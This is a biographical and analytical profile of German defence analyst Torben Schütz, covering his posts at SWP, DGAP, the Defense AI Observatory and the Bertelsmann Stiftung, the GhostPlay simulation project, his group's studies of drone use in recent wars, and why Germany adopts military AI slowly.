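# Torben Schütz: Career and Views on Military AI, German Defence and Space

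## Education, posts and co-authors

Torben Schütz is a German defence analyst who writes about military technology, German rearmament and Europe's position in space. He did his main work on artificial intelligence at the Defense AI Observatory (DAIO), a research group in Hamburg. He wrote a 2021 study of four recent wars and a 2023 study of Germany there with Heiko Borchert and Joseph Verbovszky, and the three also edited a 2024 book on 25 countries. These works are about defence AI, which is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces in anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Schütz has also worked for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank in Berlin, and for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation.

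### Hannover and Berlin, 2007–2021

Schütz earned a bachelor's degree (2007–2010) and a master's (2010–2013) in political science at Leibniz University Hannover. The dates come from his Helmut Schmidt University page, which has the most detailed record of his early career and was last updated on 6 September 2024.

He went from Hannover to the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, which advises the German parliament and government on foreign policy. He was a project assistant in its international security division from 2013 to 2016 and worked on two projects, "European Defence Monitoring" and "Permanent Monitoring and Analysis of Military Capabilities and Defence Sector Trends". Judging by their titles, the projects catalogued what European forces had and what the arms industry could make.

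From 2016 to January 2020 he was an independent adviser on security and defence policy and an associate fellow at DGAP. He was already writing about technology in those years, though not AI in particular. He wrote a journal article on the European Defence Agency, the EU body that helps member states develop equipment together. In 2017 he and Zoe Stanley-Lockman wrote a brief on "smart logistics" for the EU's security think tank in Paris. In a 2019 DGAP paper on threats from the air, he, Stanley-Lockman and Christian Mölling called for new political initiatives and new defensive systems.

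Schütz was then a research fellow for armament policy at DGAP from February 2020 to January 2021. Two of his papers came out near the end of that appointment. He wrote one, about British-German cooperation on military innovation, with Sophia Becker and Mölling. He wrote the other, *Revolutionary by Design*, alone for the French Institute of International Relations. It deals with how the American security state has used commercial companies in space, and he cites it four times in *Buying Time, Building Sovereignty* (2026).

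He stayed affiliated with DGAP after he moved to Hamburg. His January 2023 biography in IP Quarterly, DGAP's English-language magazine, lists him as an associate fellow again, in DGAP's Center for Security and Defense, while he worked at DAIO. It gives his areas of expertise as German and European defence policy, armament policy and the arms industry, military capabilities, and the future of conflict, but does not mention AI. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava that published one of the Hamburg group's papers in 2022, also lists him as an associate fellow on its undated *Torben Schütz* page.

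### The Defense AI Observatory

In February 2021 Schütz, who studies drones and radars, became a doctoral researcher at Helmut Schmidt University, the Hamburg university of the German armed forces (Bundeswehr). He joined the chair of political theory, held by Gary Schaal, who lists democratic theory, constitutional law and research on emotions among his interests on the university's website. Schaal also co-directs DAIO with Borchert, and the observatory uses the chair's postal address.

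DAIO studies how armed forces use AI, and it divides the work three ways:

- military culture, the development of concepts, and how organisations change when they innovate;
- current and future conflicts, including what forces learn from using new technology in them;
- the arms industry, and what new technology does to it.

Schütz ran the work on conflicts and Verbovszky the work on industry for *Beware the Hype* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2021), according to its authors' notes.

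DAIO is part of GhostPlay, a project that develops AI for tactical decisions. The Bundeswehr's Center for Digital and Technology Research (dtec.bw) funds GhostPlay, and NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery programme, funds dtec.bw (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, *Master and Servant*, 2023).

The group's 2021 study of four wars concentrates on drones, electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or listening to an enemy's radios and radars) and air defence. Borchert and colleagues explain that this emphasis results first of all from the focus of GhostPlay, so the project that employed them partly shaped which aspects of the wars they examined most closely. Someone who specialised in artillery or logistics might have drawn different lessons from the same wars, though that is no reason to think the group's findings are wrong.

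The 2023 study criticises the Bundeswehr at some length, even though the Bundeswehr funded it. A more likely bias is in favour of tactical AI, since people who work inside a project to build it are unlikely to conclude that it is a waste of money.

### How GhostPlay works

dtec.bw commissioned GhostPlay in 2021, as Janes, the defence publisher, reports. HENSOLDT (2021), a German maker of sensors that joined the project, expected it to run until the end of 2024 and described one of its questions as how far AI can speed up military operations and decisions.

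The "ghost" is a synthetic battlefield, and the "play" is the decision-making inside it. The project first focused on fast tactical duels over air defence, in which one side operates the radars, guns and missiles that protect a target and the other tries to blind or destroy them.

Both sides learn by deep reinforcement learning. A software agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a score for the result. Training then adjusts the agent's neural network to make choices that led to good scores more likely, without giving it a list of correct moves. The designers combine this with operations research and game theory because an attacker's best move depends on what the defender does, and the defender is learning too.

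The project's developers emphasize that last feature most. In *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success Needs Tactics"), Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal contrast it with conventional simulations, in which somebody normally has to script the enemy's important movements by hand. Scripting is slow, so analysts end up with few scenarios, and their results hold only for those. The scenarios rarely include an enemy who does something surprising.

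In GhostPlay, the attackers and defenders train against each other. If the attackers discover that they can get through by approaching low behind a wood, the defenders train against that approach until they can counter it, and the attackers then have to find something better. *Are You REDy?*, a 2026 account of the project, calls this "counterplay" and describes its aim as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that an opponent cannot exploit. The computer repeats the contest over a very large number of scenarios, and the team measures how often a tactic succeeds.

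The simulated setting has to be detailed for the results to be useful. The team builds its terrain from elevation data, building data and laser scans, with detail down to ten centimetres in places, then adds vegetation, darkness, fog, rain and snow. It also models the sensors and weapons. The developers want to transfer anything useful the software learns to training simulators and real equipment.

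In 2023, Schütz, Borchert and Christian Brandlhuber, the chief technology officer of the Munich company 21strategies, explained the method to a military readership in an article in *The Air Power Journal*. *Are You REDy?* includes an updated version of the article's comparison with older techniques. Monte Carlo simulation, for example, runs a scenario many times with random changes in the environment and sometimes in the enemy's behaviour. Because a random enemy has no intentions, it may find a gap in the defences by chance in one run but will not look for the same gap in the next, as a trained opponent would.

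Wild Hornets, a study for the German Army, tested swarms of small attack drones against a simulated Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. Against an automated Gepard, drones that flew low and slow succeeded in four missions out of ten. Drones that also divided the tasks among themselves succeeded in eight. Against a Gepard with a human operator, coordination cut the number of drones needed from about seven to four.

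These differences are striking, but the developers produced the figures in their own simulator. A well-known weakness of reinforcement learning is that an agent will exploit a mistake in the simulator as readily as a mistake by its opponent. If the simulated radar detects slightly too little at low altitude, the drones will learn to fly low. Borchert and colleagues report that in May 2024 the team transferred parts of the tactic to a real drone swarm and showed it at a Bundeswehr institute. This provides some evidence from outside the simulator, but a live demonstration is very different from combat against working air defences.

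Janes describes a naval successor to GhostPlay, called GhostPlay@SEA, for testing tactics with uncrewed boats and aircraft. Its partners include Helmut Schmidt University, HENSOLDT, 21strategies, an electronics unit of the arms maker Rheinmetall, and Borchert's consulting firm.

### The co-authors

Schütz usually writes with co-authors. His Helmut Schmidt University page lists thirteen "selected publications", the latest from June 2022, and he wrote only two of them alone, the European Defence Agency article and *Revolutionary by Design*. Borchert, Verbovszky and Mölling each co-wrote four of the others.

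Heiko Borchert is the most senior of the Hamburg trio. He has a doctorate from the University of St. Gallen and has worked on security and defence for more than 25 years. He co-directs DAIO and runs Borchert Consulting & Research. According to his profile at ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, he helped to set up consortia for EU defence projects and was "instrumental in several defence export campaigns" for large European companies. Because of his firm's part in GhostPlay@SEA, Borchert has a commercial interest in some of the technology that DAIO studies. Nothing in the published biographies suggests that Schütz shares this interest.

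Joseph Verbovszky came to DAIO from the arms industry, where he did strategic analysis and international coordination for several companies. He has a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University and wrote his doctorate at the Bundeswehr University in Munich on what he calls German structural pacifism. By this he means a policy process that puts conformity with the country's non-belligerent identity before military effect. The trio's 2023 study of Germany opens with this argument, so Schütz has put his name to Verbovszky's idea.

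The three also wrote shorter pieces together. In August 2021 they published a commentary on "War as a Service", their name for one government supplying another with a complete military package of equipment, planning, training and personnel. In an April 2022 article in *War on the Rocks*, an American defence magazine, they warned that Germany's rethink of defence policy could reinforce old habits. The GLOBSEC paper of the same year was about innovation in NATO. Schütz and Verbovszky also wrote a magazine article on Germany's defence supply network, and Schütz and Borchert wrote a newspaper piece on the value of operational experience.

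Outsiders cannot tell who wrote which passage. The trio usually list their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. The *War on the Rocks* article is an exception, with Schütz listed first. The positions in these texts, including those on AI, belong to all their authors. Schütz has published little or nothing on AI under his name alone.

In Berlin, Schütz regularly wrote with Christian Mölling, who was a senior defence analyst at DGAP. Their joint work is about threats, capabilities and procurement more than algorithms, and it continued after Schütz moved to Hamburg. In 2021 they wrote the chapter on Germany for an Italian study of missile defence, and with Florence Schimmel they wrote up a workshop on space as a common good for infrastructure and industry. Another regular co-author from the Berlin side of his work was Sophia Becker, with whom he wrote articles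 on German and European defence policy.

The largest joint work is *The Very Long Game* (2024), an open-access book of 25 national case studies of defence AI, edited by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky. They commissioned the chapters from specialists on each country, so most of the book's judgements on India or Iran, for example, are not their own.

### The Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2024–2026

Schütz joined the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 2024 as a senior expert. In May 2025 its *Torben Schütz* page listed his work as security and defence policy, military capabilities and the arms industry. By December it described him as a specialist in European space and technology policy, and in February 2026 it published a brief on commercial space that he wrote alone.

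Schütz worked at the Bertelsmann Stiftung from 2024 to 2026, according to its online profile of him in August 2026. The profile still listed him as a PhD candidate at Helmut Schmidt University, more than five years after he started the doctorate. No public profile gives his thesis topic, and no record of a completed doctorate or a new employer had been found by December 2026.

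## What recent wars show about drones and AI

In *Beware the Hype* (2021), Borchert and colleagues compared the wars in eastern Ukraine (before the full-scale invasion of 2022), Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, and found much more continuity than change in how armies used drones. Many commentators had concluded from the constant footage of drone strikes during Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in autumn 2020 that war had changed, which the paper called a great exaggeration. The full-scale war in Ukraine has since become a far bigger test of the paper's view than any of the four earlier wars.

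### The 2019 paper on air threats

Schütz takes the danger from drones seriously, despite his doubts about them. In *A New Dimension of Air-Based Threats*, Mölling, Schütz and Stanley-Lockman (2019) warned that threats from the air were growing quickly, mainly because the technologies and weapons were spreading. They expected this to make armed forces less secure at every level, from national strategy down to single engagements. They wanted Germany to start a project on short-range air defence under PESCO, the EU's framework for joint military projects, and to set up a group within NATO to develop air defence. They also thought Germany could lead in adapting arms control to the new weapons.

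Their worry about German air defence still looked justified in 2024. A paper published by the German government's academy for security policy (BAKS, 2024) described the Bundeswehr as even worse equipped than at the beginning of 2022, because Germany had given several air-defence systems to Ukraine.

### Four wars and a test for innovation

Borchert and colleagues chose these four wars partly because none was a counterinsurgency or an international intervention against local fighters, the main types of war since the Cold War. In Ukraine, Russia worked through forces it could disown. In Syria and Libya, Turkey and Russia backed opposing sides. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought each other as states, with outside help. The researchers expected future wars to have more in common with these. They also wanted to check the many analyses that called the four wars game changing.

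They take their definition of military innovation from the scholar Andrew Ross: "change in how militaries prepare for, fight and win wars". New weapons can bring about a revolution only if technology, organisation and concepts (how a force intends to fight) change together. If an air force sends drones instead of jets to destroy enemy radars on the first day of a war, the authors regard this as imitation, because the aircraft are new but the plan is decades old. They are not quite consistent, though. In the main text they say that such a swap might count as innovation if it works well enough in battle, but in a footnote they rule that out. By the looser standard in the main text, Azerbaijan's campaign might count as innovation.

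The authors also point out that soldiers accept new equipment more readily when they can use it in familiar ways, and then tend to go on fighting as before.

The authors chose the study's focus partly because of GhostPlay's priorities and partly because they believed other analysts were neglecting electronic warfare, which is hard to film.

### What drones did in Ukraine, Syria and Libya

In eastern Ukraine, Russian drones found targets for artillery, which bombarded them before tanks and infantry attacked. Soviet planners had imagined this combination decades earlier. Russia did something similar in Syria, where by one estimate only 5% of its munitions were guided. With a drone overhead to correct the aim, ordinary shells and bombs could partly replace expensive precision weapons.

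Jamming did at least as much damage to Ukraine's forces. Between 2015 and 2017, Ukraine lost 100 drones to Russian jamming and false navigation signals. The United States supplied 72 Raven drones in 2016, and separatist forces jammed them immediately. When Russian jamming forced Ukrainian soldiers to switch from their old radios to mobile phones, the Russians located the phones and shelled those positions. Borchert and colleagues therefore consider electronic warfare potentially Russia's most effective weapon in that war.

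Drones got some of their best publicity in Libya, where videos showed Turkish drones destroying several Pantsirs, Russian-made air-defence vehicles that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Khalifa Haftar's forces. The videos made the Pantsir look useless, but according to the paper, some of the vehicles were in hangars or on transporters when they were hit, and others lacked the long-range radar that was supposed to work with them. Turkey probably used its KORAL jamming system to blind or locate them. It also seems to have attacked with five or six drones at a time, while a Pantsir could reportedly track only three targets, all from the same direction. Some crews later switched from radar to cameras, apparently with success. The two sides lost at least 29 large drones in 2019 and 2020.

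The authors draw their first two findings from cases like these, that the use of drones was evolutionary and that integration decided outcomes. They use "integration" to mean connecting sensors, communications, commanders and weapons so that each can use the others. A Bayraktar TB2, the Turkish drone that attracted the most attention, costs about $2.5 million, but they argue that the real expense is connecting it to everything else.

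Their third finding is that humans remained pivotal. People planned the operations, flew the drones and decided what to attack, and none of the wars showed humans sharing command with algorithms. Even in Russia's artillery system, drones did not communicate directly with the equipment that aimed the guns. This is useful evidence about what armies had done by 2021, but weak evidence about what AI can do, because these wars involved so little of it.

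### Nagorno-Karabakh

Armenia had controlled about 20% of Azerbaijan's territory, including Nagorno-Karabakh, since the 1994 ceasefire. Azerbaijan spent much of that time and a good deal of oil money rebuilding its army to retake the region.

Azerbaijan's first ground attacks in 2020 were uncoordinated frontal assaults on fortified positions that gained little despite heavy losses. The air campaign went better. Azerbaijan fitted old An-2 crop dusters with remote controls and flew them towards Armenian positions as bait. When the defenders reacted, they revealed their locations to other aircraft. TB2 drones and Israeli Harops (loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it) attacked the radars and launchers. Without air defences, the Armenians could no longer see what was coming or coordinate a response. Drones then directed artillery onto their tanks and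 guns, and Azerbaijani ground forces advanced.

Borchert and colleagues accept that drones were important at every stage, but argue that they succeeded because of Armenia's weakness and Turkey's help. The TB2s flew too high for most of Armenia's Soviet-era air defences. Armenia had recently bought 35 more launchers of one such type from Jordan, which had not upgraded them since the 1980s. Armenia kept three of its four more modern S-300 systems outside Nagorno-Karabakh, and its four new Russian fighters never took off. It managed to jam the drones for only four days. Reports suggest that about a quarter of the soldiers it called to the front did not turn up.

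Turkey, meanwhile, offered its partners much more than aircraft. The authors list:

- drones designed to work with Turkish missiles and electronic-warfare equipment;
- operations centres in Turkey that flew the missions;
- commanders to plan operations, and troops and advisers on the ground;
- training for local drone pilots and air-defence crews before the war;
- close coordination between the drones and local forces, such as Azerbaijan's artillery;
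- engineers who could improve the equipment on the spot.

According to Russian press reports, Turkey had 50 instructors, 90 military advisers and around 20 drone operators in Azerbaijan. It also stationed six F-16 jets there as a warning to others, and allegedly sent up to 1,300 Syrian and 150 Libyan fighters. The exact numbers are uncertain, and one of the main reports relies on unnamed sources. The Policy Center for the New South's *Outsourcing Violence* (2021) also supports the presence of Syrian fighters, citing a United Nations working group that found "widespread reports" of Azerbaijan using them with Turkish assistance.

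Azerbaijan lost 13 drones in a short clash with Armenia in July 2020, yet its drones survived much better that autumn. The authors suggest that either the July losses were a deliberate deception or other factors, such as electronic warfare and the Turkish F-16s, explain the difference.

All this shows that drones alone were not enough to win the war, but the failure of Azerbaijan's early ground attacks suggests that it would have struggled without them. *The Turkish “All-Inclusive” Package Of Military Service And The Nagorny Karabakh Case* studies the same Turkish support but credits the victory to Azerbaijan's technological superiority. The two explanations are compatible if that superiority came as part of the Turkish package.

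### Warstreaming

"Warstreaming" is the authors' term for live battlefield video that a warring party uses to influence opinion. Rebels and the Islamic State did it in Syria, and the defence ministries adopted it in Nagorno-Karabakh. Baykar, the maker of the TB2, had built a video-streaming system for its drones.

The fourth finding is that this footage misleads analysts, because a drone's camera records its successes but not the jamming that made them possible. A lack of footage can also mislead. The authors note that there was little drone footage from eastern Ukraine, so people saw the fighting there as a grinding ground war and may have underestimated the drones.

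The side that publishes the videos may not benefit for long, because viewers get used to them and the footage can reveal too much. An air-defence expert the authors interviewed noticed how quickly some drone pilots over Nagorno-Karabakh fired after finding a target, which suggested that they were not Azerbaijanis. The authors also speculated that demand for new images would encourage riskier flying, perhaps with the first-person view that drone racers use. First-person-view drones did become one of the main weapons in Ukraine, but because they were cheap and accurate rather than to meet demand for new images.

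### War as a Service

The authors' fifth finding, War as a Service, is the only major new development they see in the four wars. The receiving government lets its ally run much of the campaign, and the ally keeps control of its own equipment and people. This differs from hiring mercenaries because the supplier is another government. It also lets a weak army skip years of reform, at least for one campaign.

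*War as a Service* (2021), the trio's commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that training and planning together can bring two governments closer and make it harder for others to interfere in their relationship. A supplier also needs a strong arms industry of its own, since other countries can block exports of parts. Canada did this to Turkey when it suspended sales of the camera used on the TB2 drone.

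The commentary also includes the awkward concession that, in principle, states have supported allies in this way since at least the early modern era. The authors maintain that cutting-edge and commercial technologies give the old practice a new meaning. That is reasonable, but other people were making roughly the same argument about drones. If a new combination of old elements is enough to make War as a Service new, it's not obvious why it isn't enough for drone warfare.

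Libya shows how the model can fail. Haftar's forces could not combine the help he took from Egypt, the Emirates and the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Emirati pilots flew Chinese-made drones, apparently without engineers on hand to improve them, while Turkey's engineers updated their drones' software during the campaign. Borchert and colleagues admit that the evidence for their explanation is weak. They also expect War as a Service to lose most of its advantage when both sides have it, and note that in Azerbaijan it had worked only for an air offensive against a much weaker opponent.

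The Turkish engineers illustrate another of the group's interests, the value of combat experience. On 27 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Borchert and Schütz published an article in the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* called "Die neue Währung heißt Einsatzerfahrung" ("The New Currency Is Operational Experience"). German industry has since gained some of this experience. Euromaidan Press, summarising a report in the magazine *Spiegel*, says German drone engineers had to abandon theory and learn at the Ukrainian front. However, the 2021 study cautions that experience can also reinforce an army's old habits.

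### The case that drones have transformed war

The opposing view is much stronger now than in 2021, and its best argument is the number of drones used in Ukraine. Capaul (2025), in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, reports that Ukraine's forces received about 1.3 million small drones from domestic production in 2024, or roughly 3,500 a day. Capaul, a researcher at ETH Zürich, also cites an estimate that drones were causing around 70% of personnel losses on both sides by mid-2025. The production figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which has an interest in a high number, and the casualty figure from press reporting. Even if both are somewhat too high, nothing in the four earlier wars was comparable. Borchert and colleagues themselves observed that none of those wars involved large numbers of unmanned weapons, apart from loitering munitions.

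Soldiers also describe a change in how they fight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, who analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Euronews (2026), "In the past year, I've seen one tank on the battlefield." He rejected the German military's view that tanks matter most and said the old approaches would not work.

Ukraine's military organisation has changed too. Augen geradeaus!'s *Ukraine stellt neue Teilstreitkraft auf* (2024) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in February 2024 to create a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. A supporter of this view can therefore argue that Ukraine meets the Hamburg group's own test, because it has new technology, a new organisation to use it and a new concept, in which small drones do much of the killing that artillery and tanks used to do.

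AI could take this further. A drone normally needs a radio link and a skilled pilot, and jamming can cut the link in the last seconds before impact. Software that recognises the target can steer the drone the rest of the way, which also makes the pilot's job easier. Other software can search drone video for targets faster than people can. If such tools became cheap enough to put on every drone, they would reduce two of the main limits on drones that the 2021 study identified, jamming and the need for expert operators.

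### The five findings after Ukraine

The first finding, that the use of drones is merely evolutionary, has not held for Ukraine. It still fairly describes the four earlier wars, and the authors wrote only that major change had "not yet" arrived. But they also wrote that Ukraine seemed to have bet on drone technology, while the Russian-backed side had the advantage of an integrated force. More than four years into the full-scale war, that bet looks much better than they suggested.

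People still disagree about what the 70% figure means. A weapon can cause most of the casualties without deciding who wins, as artillery often did in the First World War. Kunertova and Herzog (2024) studied new weapons in Russia's war on Ukraine and found large gaps between expectations and battlefield results. They argue that new technology has rarely determined victory in land warfare. This is a good argument against expecting drones to win the war for one side, but armies can change how they fight even if neither side wins.

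The authors' emphasis on electronic warfare has held up better. Gustav Freimann, a former Bundeswehr sergeant who joined Ukraine's International Legion in 2022, told the trade site Spartanat that it was the most efficient defence against drones, though too complicated to give to every soldier. This is one soldier's opinion, but it fits with the effort both armies have put into jamming. Both have also found a way around jamming, and many drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly, a drawback worth accepting only because jamming works so well against radio-controlled drones.

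The second finding, on integration, has the best support, including from people who think drones have transformed war. The Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi calls drones the main weapon in the war, but in stol.it's *Ukraine kündigt Angriffe auf alle Wildberries-Lager an* he argues that an army cannot simply plug them in and has to adapt as a whole. Borchert and colleagues had criticised "plug-and-play" approaches in almost the same terms. Zhluktenko is right that an army can buy drones at the last moment, since the models change so fast, but it can't acquire trained crews and working communications that way.

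Humans have also remained pivotal, although this finding is the most likely to become outdated. Russia had carried out roughly 2,800 strikes with its Lancet loitering munition by mid-2024, according to the open-source counts in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press. These counts do not show how often software guided the weapon, let alone chose the target. The better-documented form of autonomy in Ukraine is limited to following a target for the final stretch after a pilot has selected it on a screen. There is much less evidence of drones choosing their own targets on a large scale. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for more specific language in debates about military AI. Such language is useful here because an army might use "AI" in most of its drones and still leave every decision to attack to a person.

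Warstreaming still distorts judgement because both sides choose which strikes to publish, and viewers see few of the misses. This was a good reason to doubt the importance of drones in 2021, but it is a weaker one now that production and casualty estimates also suggest drones are important.

The war in Ukraine has hardly tested War as a Service, because Western governments have supplied weapons, training and intelligence but have not sent their own units to run Ukraine's campaign, as Turkey reportedly did for Azerbaijan. The finding therefore still depends mainly on Syria, western Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, three conflicts in which the supplier could take part without much risk of a war with a major power.

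## Why Germany adopts military AI slowly

In their 2023 study of Germany, *Master and Servant*, Borchert and colleagues write that the Bundeswehr has many AI projects but no clear account of their purpose. They blame this mainly on strategic culture, arguing that German decision-makers care more about whether the public will accept a military technology than about what it would achieve in battle. In the title, the "servant" is AI, which Germany treats as a tool under human command, and the "master" is the existing set of procedures, which every new idea has to fit into.

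The authors interviewed more than a dozen senior officers and industry experts between March 2022 and March 2023. They also read ministry concept papers and budget laws, and analysed some project budgets that are not public. This gave them information outsiders could not get, but all the interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot check who supplied a claim or what that person stood to gain. A revised version of the study became the German chapter of *The Very Long Game* (2024).

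### Structural pacifism

Verbovszky's idea of structural pacifism combines a national identity with a way of making decisions. After 1945, West Germany defined itself against its authoritarian past, and its politicians drew lessons from it such as "Never Again War", "Never Again Alone" and "Never Again Auschwitz". These lessons can contradict each other, since stopping a genocide may require a war.

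Decision-making also slows adoption because the Chancellery, five ministries, the coalition parties and even small groups of MPs all have interests to protect. Before a proposal reaches a committee, officials therefore design it so that everyone can agree to it, a practice the authors call "reverse consensus". As a result, only proposals that offend nobody get through. The authors acknowledge that the fear of repeating the past also helped to stabilise German democracy.

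They extend the argument to technology by drawing on research into German nanotechnology policy and a study of space policy by Kober and Schütz. They find that in both fields, and in AI, the government pays little attention to military uses and puts risks and preventive regulation first. The national AI strategy of 2018 and its 2020 update leave out defence. In its own 2019 concept paper on AI, the defence ministry wrote that the Bundeswehr does not drive AI innovation and will mostly adapt civilian products.

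This fits the theory but does not prove it. The government may have left defence out of a civilian strategy because it expected the defence ministry to write its own.

### Small additions to large programmes

The ministry has to describe the armed forces' needs in general terms, without naming a technology, so planners who do not know what AI can do will ask for a better version of what they already have. AI then becomes one component of a large programme, such as the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project for a new fighter jet and accompanying drones. This is politically safe, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards what the AI cost or whether it helped.

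Borchert and colleagues list 20 projects. Thirteen fit only one category each. Of these, nine deal with command or surveillance, for example software that combines sensor data into a picture of undersea activity. Three cover support functions such as navigation and testing, and only one, GhostPlay's drone-swarm study Wild Hornets, is about attacking a target. The other seven projects span more than one category, and some of them connect sensors to weapons.

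Based on an interview, the authors attribute the focus on surveillance to the fact that such software attracts little political attention, so the Bundeswehr can experiment with it freely. However, they chose the projects to show the variety of work under way, so the counts do not cover every project. *The Very Long Game* also finds that surveillance, often with drones, is the most common military use of AI across its 25 countries. These include Russia and Israel, so German pacifism cannot be the only reason for the focus on surveillance.

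The AI in service by 2023 was modest. Defence ministry staff used Preview, a program that searches public sources for signs of a coming crisis and tracks more than 60 indicators. The air force's IRIS-T missile had image processing to help it ignore decoys. The Bundeswehr's IT company had developed an app that suggested clothing sizes, but the forces were still evaluating it. The authors admit that it is hard to say where ordinary automation ends and AI begins.

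Some of the obstacles they found outside the ministry look clearly cultural. More than 70 German universities had adopted "civil clauses", voluntary commitments not to do defence research, and the German Research Center for AI did no defence work either. Others look more like ordinary shortages and poor organisation. Air force headquarters had one desk officer for AI, and the navy had earlier removed advanced technology from its ships to save money.

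### The €50 million estimate

The study's most quotable number is that Germany spent around €50 million a year on AI software for defence. The authors built it from these parts:

| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg | €5–7.5 million | Four-year total of €20–30 million |
| MissionLab at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich | About €5 million | Total of about €20 million |
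| AI in Eastern Flank, a surveillance project | Low single-digit millions | Authors' guess |
| AI for the new fighter and drones in FCAS | Low double-digit millions | Authors' guess |
| Projects the authors did not know about | Not stated | Reserve |

Hamburg and Munich together account for €10–12.5 million, or 20–25% of the total. The remaining €37.5–40 million is almost entirely for the fighter and the reserve. If Eastern Flank accounts for €3 million and the fighter for €10 million, the reserve is around €25 million, half of the total. If the fighter instead accounts for €30 million, the reserve is around €5 million. The paper does not include enough detail to show which is closer.

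They acknowledge this in the body of the study, where they write that they "speculate" about the fighter and call the total a rough estimate. In their summary, they present the figure more confidently, as the result of analysing non-public budgets.

The Hamburg figure includes GhostPlay and a project to diagnose faults on the International Space Station, which barely counts as defence AI. The Hamburg and Munich projects also get EU money through dtec.bw, so not all of the spending comes from the defence ministry.

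The estimate suggests that Germany was spending tens of millions of euros on military AI software when the government had promised €5 billion by 2025 for its national AI strategy, but it is too imprecise to measure growth. The 2024 version of the study repeated the €50 million figure, although one budget line that included AI had risen from €16 million to €667 million in a year. The authors suspected that much of the increase made up for cuts elsewhere, but the government had published no breakdown.

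### The four recommendations

Borchert and colleagues want the defence ministry to:

- state which military capabilities AI should improve and by when, and turn the army's test units into a permanent laboratory for the whole Bundeswehr;
- give AI a place in industrial policy, with agreed terms for sharing military data and with the Bundeswehr as a demanding first customer;
- choose an international role, such as offering partners computing infrastructure, AI opponents for exercises or a test centre for responsible military AI;
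- work out how to certify and approve AI systems.

For the first of these, they would sort projects by the "three waves" of AI described by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. First-wave systems follow rules written by experts. Second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Third-wave systems are supposed to understand their context and the consequences of their actions. The authors think armed forces rely too heavily on the second approach, because data from real combat is scarce and an enemy can jam the links that carry it.

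Certification is difficult because a weapon's original manufacturer remains responsible for it even when another company's software changes how it behaves. The manufacturer therefore has a good reason to refuse the software. The authors see no easy solution, but suggest testing the AI in a detailed simulation.

Simulation comes up in three of the four recommendations. They want the Bundeswehr to buy AI that needs little data and takes account of context, and GhostPlay and its partner 21strategies are trying to develop AI like this. Testing software in a simulator before trusting it with a missile is sensible, but the ministry would need advice from people with no stake in the method before spending much money on it.

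### Human control and arms control

The study's discussion of ethics mostly describes German policy. Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons, and the belief that a human must stay "in the loop" dominates its political debate. A human in the loop takes part in a machine's decisions, above all decisions to use force. The authors quote Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the air force: "We don't want autonomous weapon systems we can no longer control." One interviewee described the purpose of military AI as "humanitarian precision", which the authors interpret as a phrase that makes fast, accurate weapons acceptable to politicians in a risk-averse society.

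Their own, narrower criticism is that German officers discuss ethics almost entirely in connection with autonomous weapons, although AI has many other military uses. They also complain that the ministry asks for ethical principles but gives only vague guidance on how to build them into software. They do not call for removing people from decisions to use force, and they think Germany could offer its ethical expertise to allies.

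The opening chapter of *The Very Long Game* makes a bolder forecast, without recommending it, that two changes could transform warfare: a move to third-wave AI and a relaxation of the human-in-the-loop principle. The chapter's author writes as "I", so these judgements may not be Schütz's.

Schütz had written about limiting weapons before he joined DAIO. *German Leadership in Arms Control*, which he and Mölling published in June 2019, argued that German thinking on arms control was stuck in the Cold War. They wrote that Germans tend to equate arms control with getting rid of weapons, when its real purpose is to make war less likely by increasing transparency and limiting the most destabilising military options. The German Foreign Office funded the research.

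The main example is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Counting this equipment leaves out the network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons, on which a modern force depends at least as much. It also leaves out any dependence on allies, as when one country supplies the fighters for an air operation and another the tanker aircraft.

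Mölling and Schütz wanted Germany to be more realistic about arms control by accepting that it can manage only a few risks, basing it on how armed forces work today, and agreeing a position with allies before negotiating with Russia. They would have kept the existing arrangements for inspections and observation flights but rebuilt the conventional forces treaty with limits that took account of quality as well as numbers.

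They do not explain how inspectors would measure quality, which is much harder than counting tanks. The problem would probably be worse for software, but they do not discuss AI. Their examples of new technology are drones and hypersonic weapons.

### Culture, money or law

The group made earlier versions of this argument in two publications from 2022. In February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point, in defence policy and a special fund of €100 billion for the Bundeswehr. Six weeks later, Schütz, Verbovszky and Borchert warned in *Beware of Potemkin* (2022) that the change might be a façade. They pointed to the taboo on the word "war" in German politics and to the long argument over armed drones, which they thought showed how scepticism about technology held back innovation.

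Schütz and colleagues wrote at least as much about money and law, though. The government planned to keep the regular defence budget flat at €50.1 billion until 2026. Value-added tax would reduce the special fund's buying power to €84 billion. Parliament's budget committee had to approve every contract above €25 million, which gave interested parties a chance to interfere. Schütz and colleagues wanted to abolish that threshold and create a permanent budget for innovation and experiments.

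The other publication, *Adaptive Portfolio*, is a report on innovation in NATO with Borchert as lead author. According to GLOBSEC's *Future Security & Defence Council*, the main message at the report's launch events was that technology, organisation and concepts have to change together. *Beware the Hype* had applied the same test to drones.

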